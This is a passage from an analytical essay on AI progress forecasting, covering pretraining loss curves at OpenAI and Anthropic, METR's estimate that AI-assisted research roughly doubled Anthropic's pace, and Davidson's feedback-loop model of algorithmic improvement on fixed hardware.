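C(t) is the training compute in year t, and A(t) falls as methods improve. Suppose a new model performs as well as the old method would with 100 times the compute. The laboratory may have used 100 times the compute, ten times the compute with a method ten times as efficient, or the same compute with a method 100 times as efficient. In each case, the model appears at the same point on the chart.

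Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. There, larger runs with an unchanged method would follow the old curve. Runs with a better method would fall below it, and their horizontal distance from the curve would measure the compute-equivalent gain. A laboratory would still need several smaller runs with each method to learn whether the gain depends on scale. Even then, the plot would not show whether people or AI had found the better method.

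It would also not show whether the gain came from the model or its training data. To separate the two, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of recipe and data, using one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while better architectures, optimizers and settings brought 3.7. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44, or 1.9-fold a year.

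Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. The same problem affects OpenAI's curve if the company changed its training data along with its methods. The experiment was also about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's training run, so it shows how one could divide the credit, but we cannot use its results to work out the division at OpenAI in 2026.

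### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

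This is what gw's explanation would predict, since a laboratory that never paused has less catching up to do. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster, neither a pause at OpenAI nor a problem with OpenAI's test or tokenizer can fully explain the faster fall.

The two companies' values cannot be compared directly, because they measured loss on different data. Repetitive code may be easier for a model to predict than an unusual research program, so the same model could score 0.8 on one collection and 1.2 on another. Different tokenizers also distort the comparison. A fair comparison would require testing all the companies' models on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Comparing the direction of each company's curve is safer, though a fall of 0.1 may not mean the same amount of progress on both.

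### Why the capability indices did not jump

Results on other tests did not speed up along with pretraining, though one might have expected them to. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

In a short research note on 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested as an explanation that performance on these indices depends both on how well the base model predicts and on how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens. The indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher by reasoning better even when its pretraining loss stays the same. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on each factor. METR says it reviews such notes less carefully than its reports, and this one may not represent the organisation's view.

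The timing fits, since OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while reasoning training was advancing quickly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but very different capability scores. Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed the loss.

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, reasoning contributes 12 of those points and pretraining 2, and in 2026 reasoning contributes 6 and pretraining 8. The index would show no break, although pretraining had overtaken reasoning as the larger source of progress. Tests that require an immediate answer would be a good way to check the hypothesis of METR's researchers, because models can't use extra tokens to reason. If the researchers are right, these tests should show slow progress during the plateau and faster progress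 in 2026.

Forecasters therefore need to track both the indices, which did not show the change in pretraining in 2026, and pretraining loss, which did not show the gains from reasoning training.

The difference also affects what a limit on loss would achieve. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to lower loss past certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. According to Lorica, Anthropic objected that this would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the wait looking for better training methods. They would still have the chips and researchers to do both.

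### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where progress is also easiest to measure.

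Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

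Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup was close to 1.3 or 3. The evidence is therefore consistent with both a modest change and one that fits three years of progress at the earlier pace into each year.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast and 80% of the added speed comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

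Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions, and described in general terms what they covered. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

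The redactions are weak evidence that ideas are valuable. Anthropic's largest rivals already have enormous compute. If Anthropic thinks a written description could still speed up their work, it must believe that some of its knowledge is quite valuable even to a company that can buy all the chips it wants.

Anthropic's public statements had been slightly more cautious. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July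 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Did reasoning training simply reach Anthropic late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. The pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but this reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. The pace of Anthropic's progress didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

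People attributed the speedup at OpenAI to reasoning training, since coding programs were not yet good enough to have caused it. They now attribute the speedup at Anthropic to AI-assisted research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause should not again be large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic about a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

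This is a good objection to reading too much into a single break in the trend, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI helped Anthropic in late 2025. But METR also had interviews and internal data, and its 80% estimate is about the current acceleration, not its start.

Reasoning training hardly changes pretraining loss, so if it were the whole explanation, Anthropic's loss should have kept falling at its old rate. METR thinks the loss probably fell faster in 2026. This suggests that something in pretraining improved too, although a larger training run could have caused the faster fall without any help from AI.

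A larger model may also explain part of the improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit fairly well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes a faster trend. Greater scale would then account for some of the apparent acceleration, leaving less for AI-assisted research to explain.

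### How AI research could feed on itself

AI assistance matters more if each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses the case in which AI systems do all the software research on a fixed amount of hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop that works roughly as follows.

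AI systems look for better training methods and more efficient ways to run models. When they find some, the same chips can run more copies of the AI, or more capable ones. The laboratory can then put more research effort into finding further improvements without buying hardware. Those are harder to find, because the AI systems have already found the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the research effort or the difficulty grows faster.

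Many models of this loop use a quantity called r to compare the two:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency, r is 1. When r is above 1, each improvement supplies more than enough effort for the next one of the same size, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows.

A simple version of the model shows how much depends on r. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

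| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43 months | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 1.6 years |

At r = 0.7, AI systems still multiply efficiency a thousandfold without any new chips, but they take over a decade to do it. Distinguishing r = 0.7 from r = 1.2 would require quite precise measurements, and public estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than these two values do. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is not enough to determine which value is right, because the company's hardware was also growing.

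### Compute for experiments

The simple model includes only research effort, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A thousand AI researchers on the same chips have no more compute for experiments than ten people had. They may have less, because the AI researchers also run on chips.

Suppose a project takes seven days of thinking and programming and seven days of training runs. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast, the project takes just over seven days instead of fourteen, which is less than twice as fast. Making the AI researchers even faster would hardly help. To shorten the project much more, they would have to choose better experiments. If they could halve the compute used for testing by recognising bad ideas in advance, the project would take about three and a half days. The potential savings may be large, since most of the human work in the NanoGPT competition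 went into ideas that failed.

Better algorithms can also let a laboratory run more experiments. If a training method is twice as efficient, the laboratory can train test models of the same quality with half the compute, so it can train twice as many. This helps less when the laboratory wants to know what happens at the frontier, where experiments have to be large because the real training run is large.

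Pachocki's comparison with mathematics is therefore somewhat optimistic. In both fields, a program can check an AI system's results. But checking most proofs takes far less compute than testing a new pretraining method, which requires training at least one model.

### Methods that pay off only with more compute

The other possible obstacle is that many improvements work better at larger scales, as the Transformer did. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts models reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. An estimate of r based on past progress would include the larger gain, so it would be too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

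Davidson then asks how a company would measure progress in practice. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should also train a model with its 2026 methods using only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5.

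Davidson considers this a small correction and expects it to be even smaller in practice, because companies probably measure their methods every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so extra compute adds little to a new method's value before the company measures it. He concludes that scale-dependent methods are probably not a significant obstacle.

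Whether the correction matters depends on how close r is to 1. Suppose research inputs grew 2.7-fold during the year in Davidson's example. A 3.3-fold gain gives an r of about 1.2, while a 2.5-fold gain gives about 0.9. This modest correction changes the prediction from accelerating to slowing progress. Frequent measurement would shrink the correction, but nobody outside the companies knows how they measure. Davidson asks them to publish the performance of each year's methods at the previous year's compute, which would help answer this question and interpret OpenAI's loss curve.

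Even with better measurement, AI researchers on fixed hardware may reject a method that helps only at a scale they cannot test, just as a laboratory with few chips might.

### Buying ideas with compute

For most of AI's history, a laboratory could treat chips and researchers as separate expenses. AI-assisted research makes them partly overlap, because chips can also run AI systems that invent new methods. The same chips can test those methods or train a larger model, and a laboratory can move them between these uses as the returns change.

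This weakens the claim that compute cannot make up for a weak idea, but only in that compute can be used to search for a better one. Adding compute to an inefficient method still leaves it inefficient, while finding a replacement may remove the weakness altogether. A capable AI researcher with access to LSTMs and a modest number of chips could plausibly have discovered the advantage of Transformers, because it was already almost eightfold in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The same researcher might have missed an improvement that was too slight to notice in small-scale tests and became important only at the frontier.

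The search also depends on AI systems that are already good at research, which laboratories built with the help of many earlier human ideas. Forecasters can no longer treat the growth of compute and the discovery of methods as separate trends, since more compute may speed up discovery. But they still need to know how much progress each chip adds when it runs AI researchers or their experiments, and laboratories have published very little that would help them estimate this.
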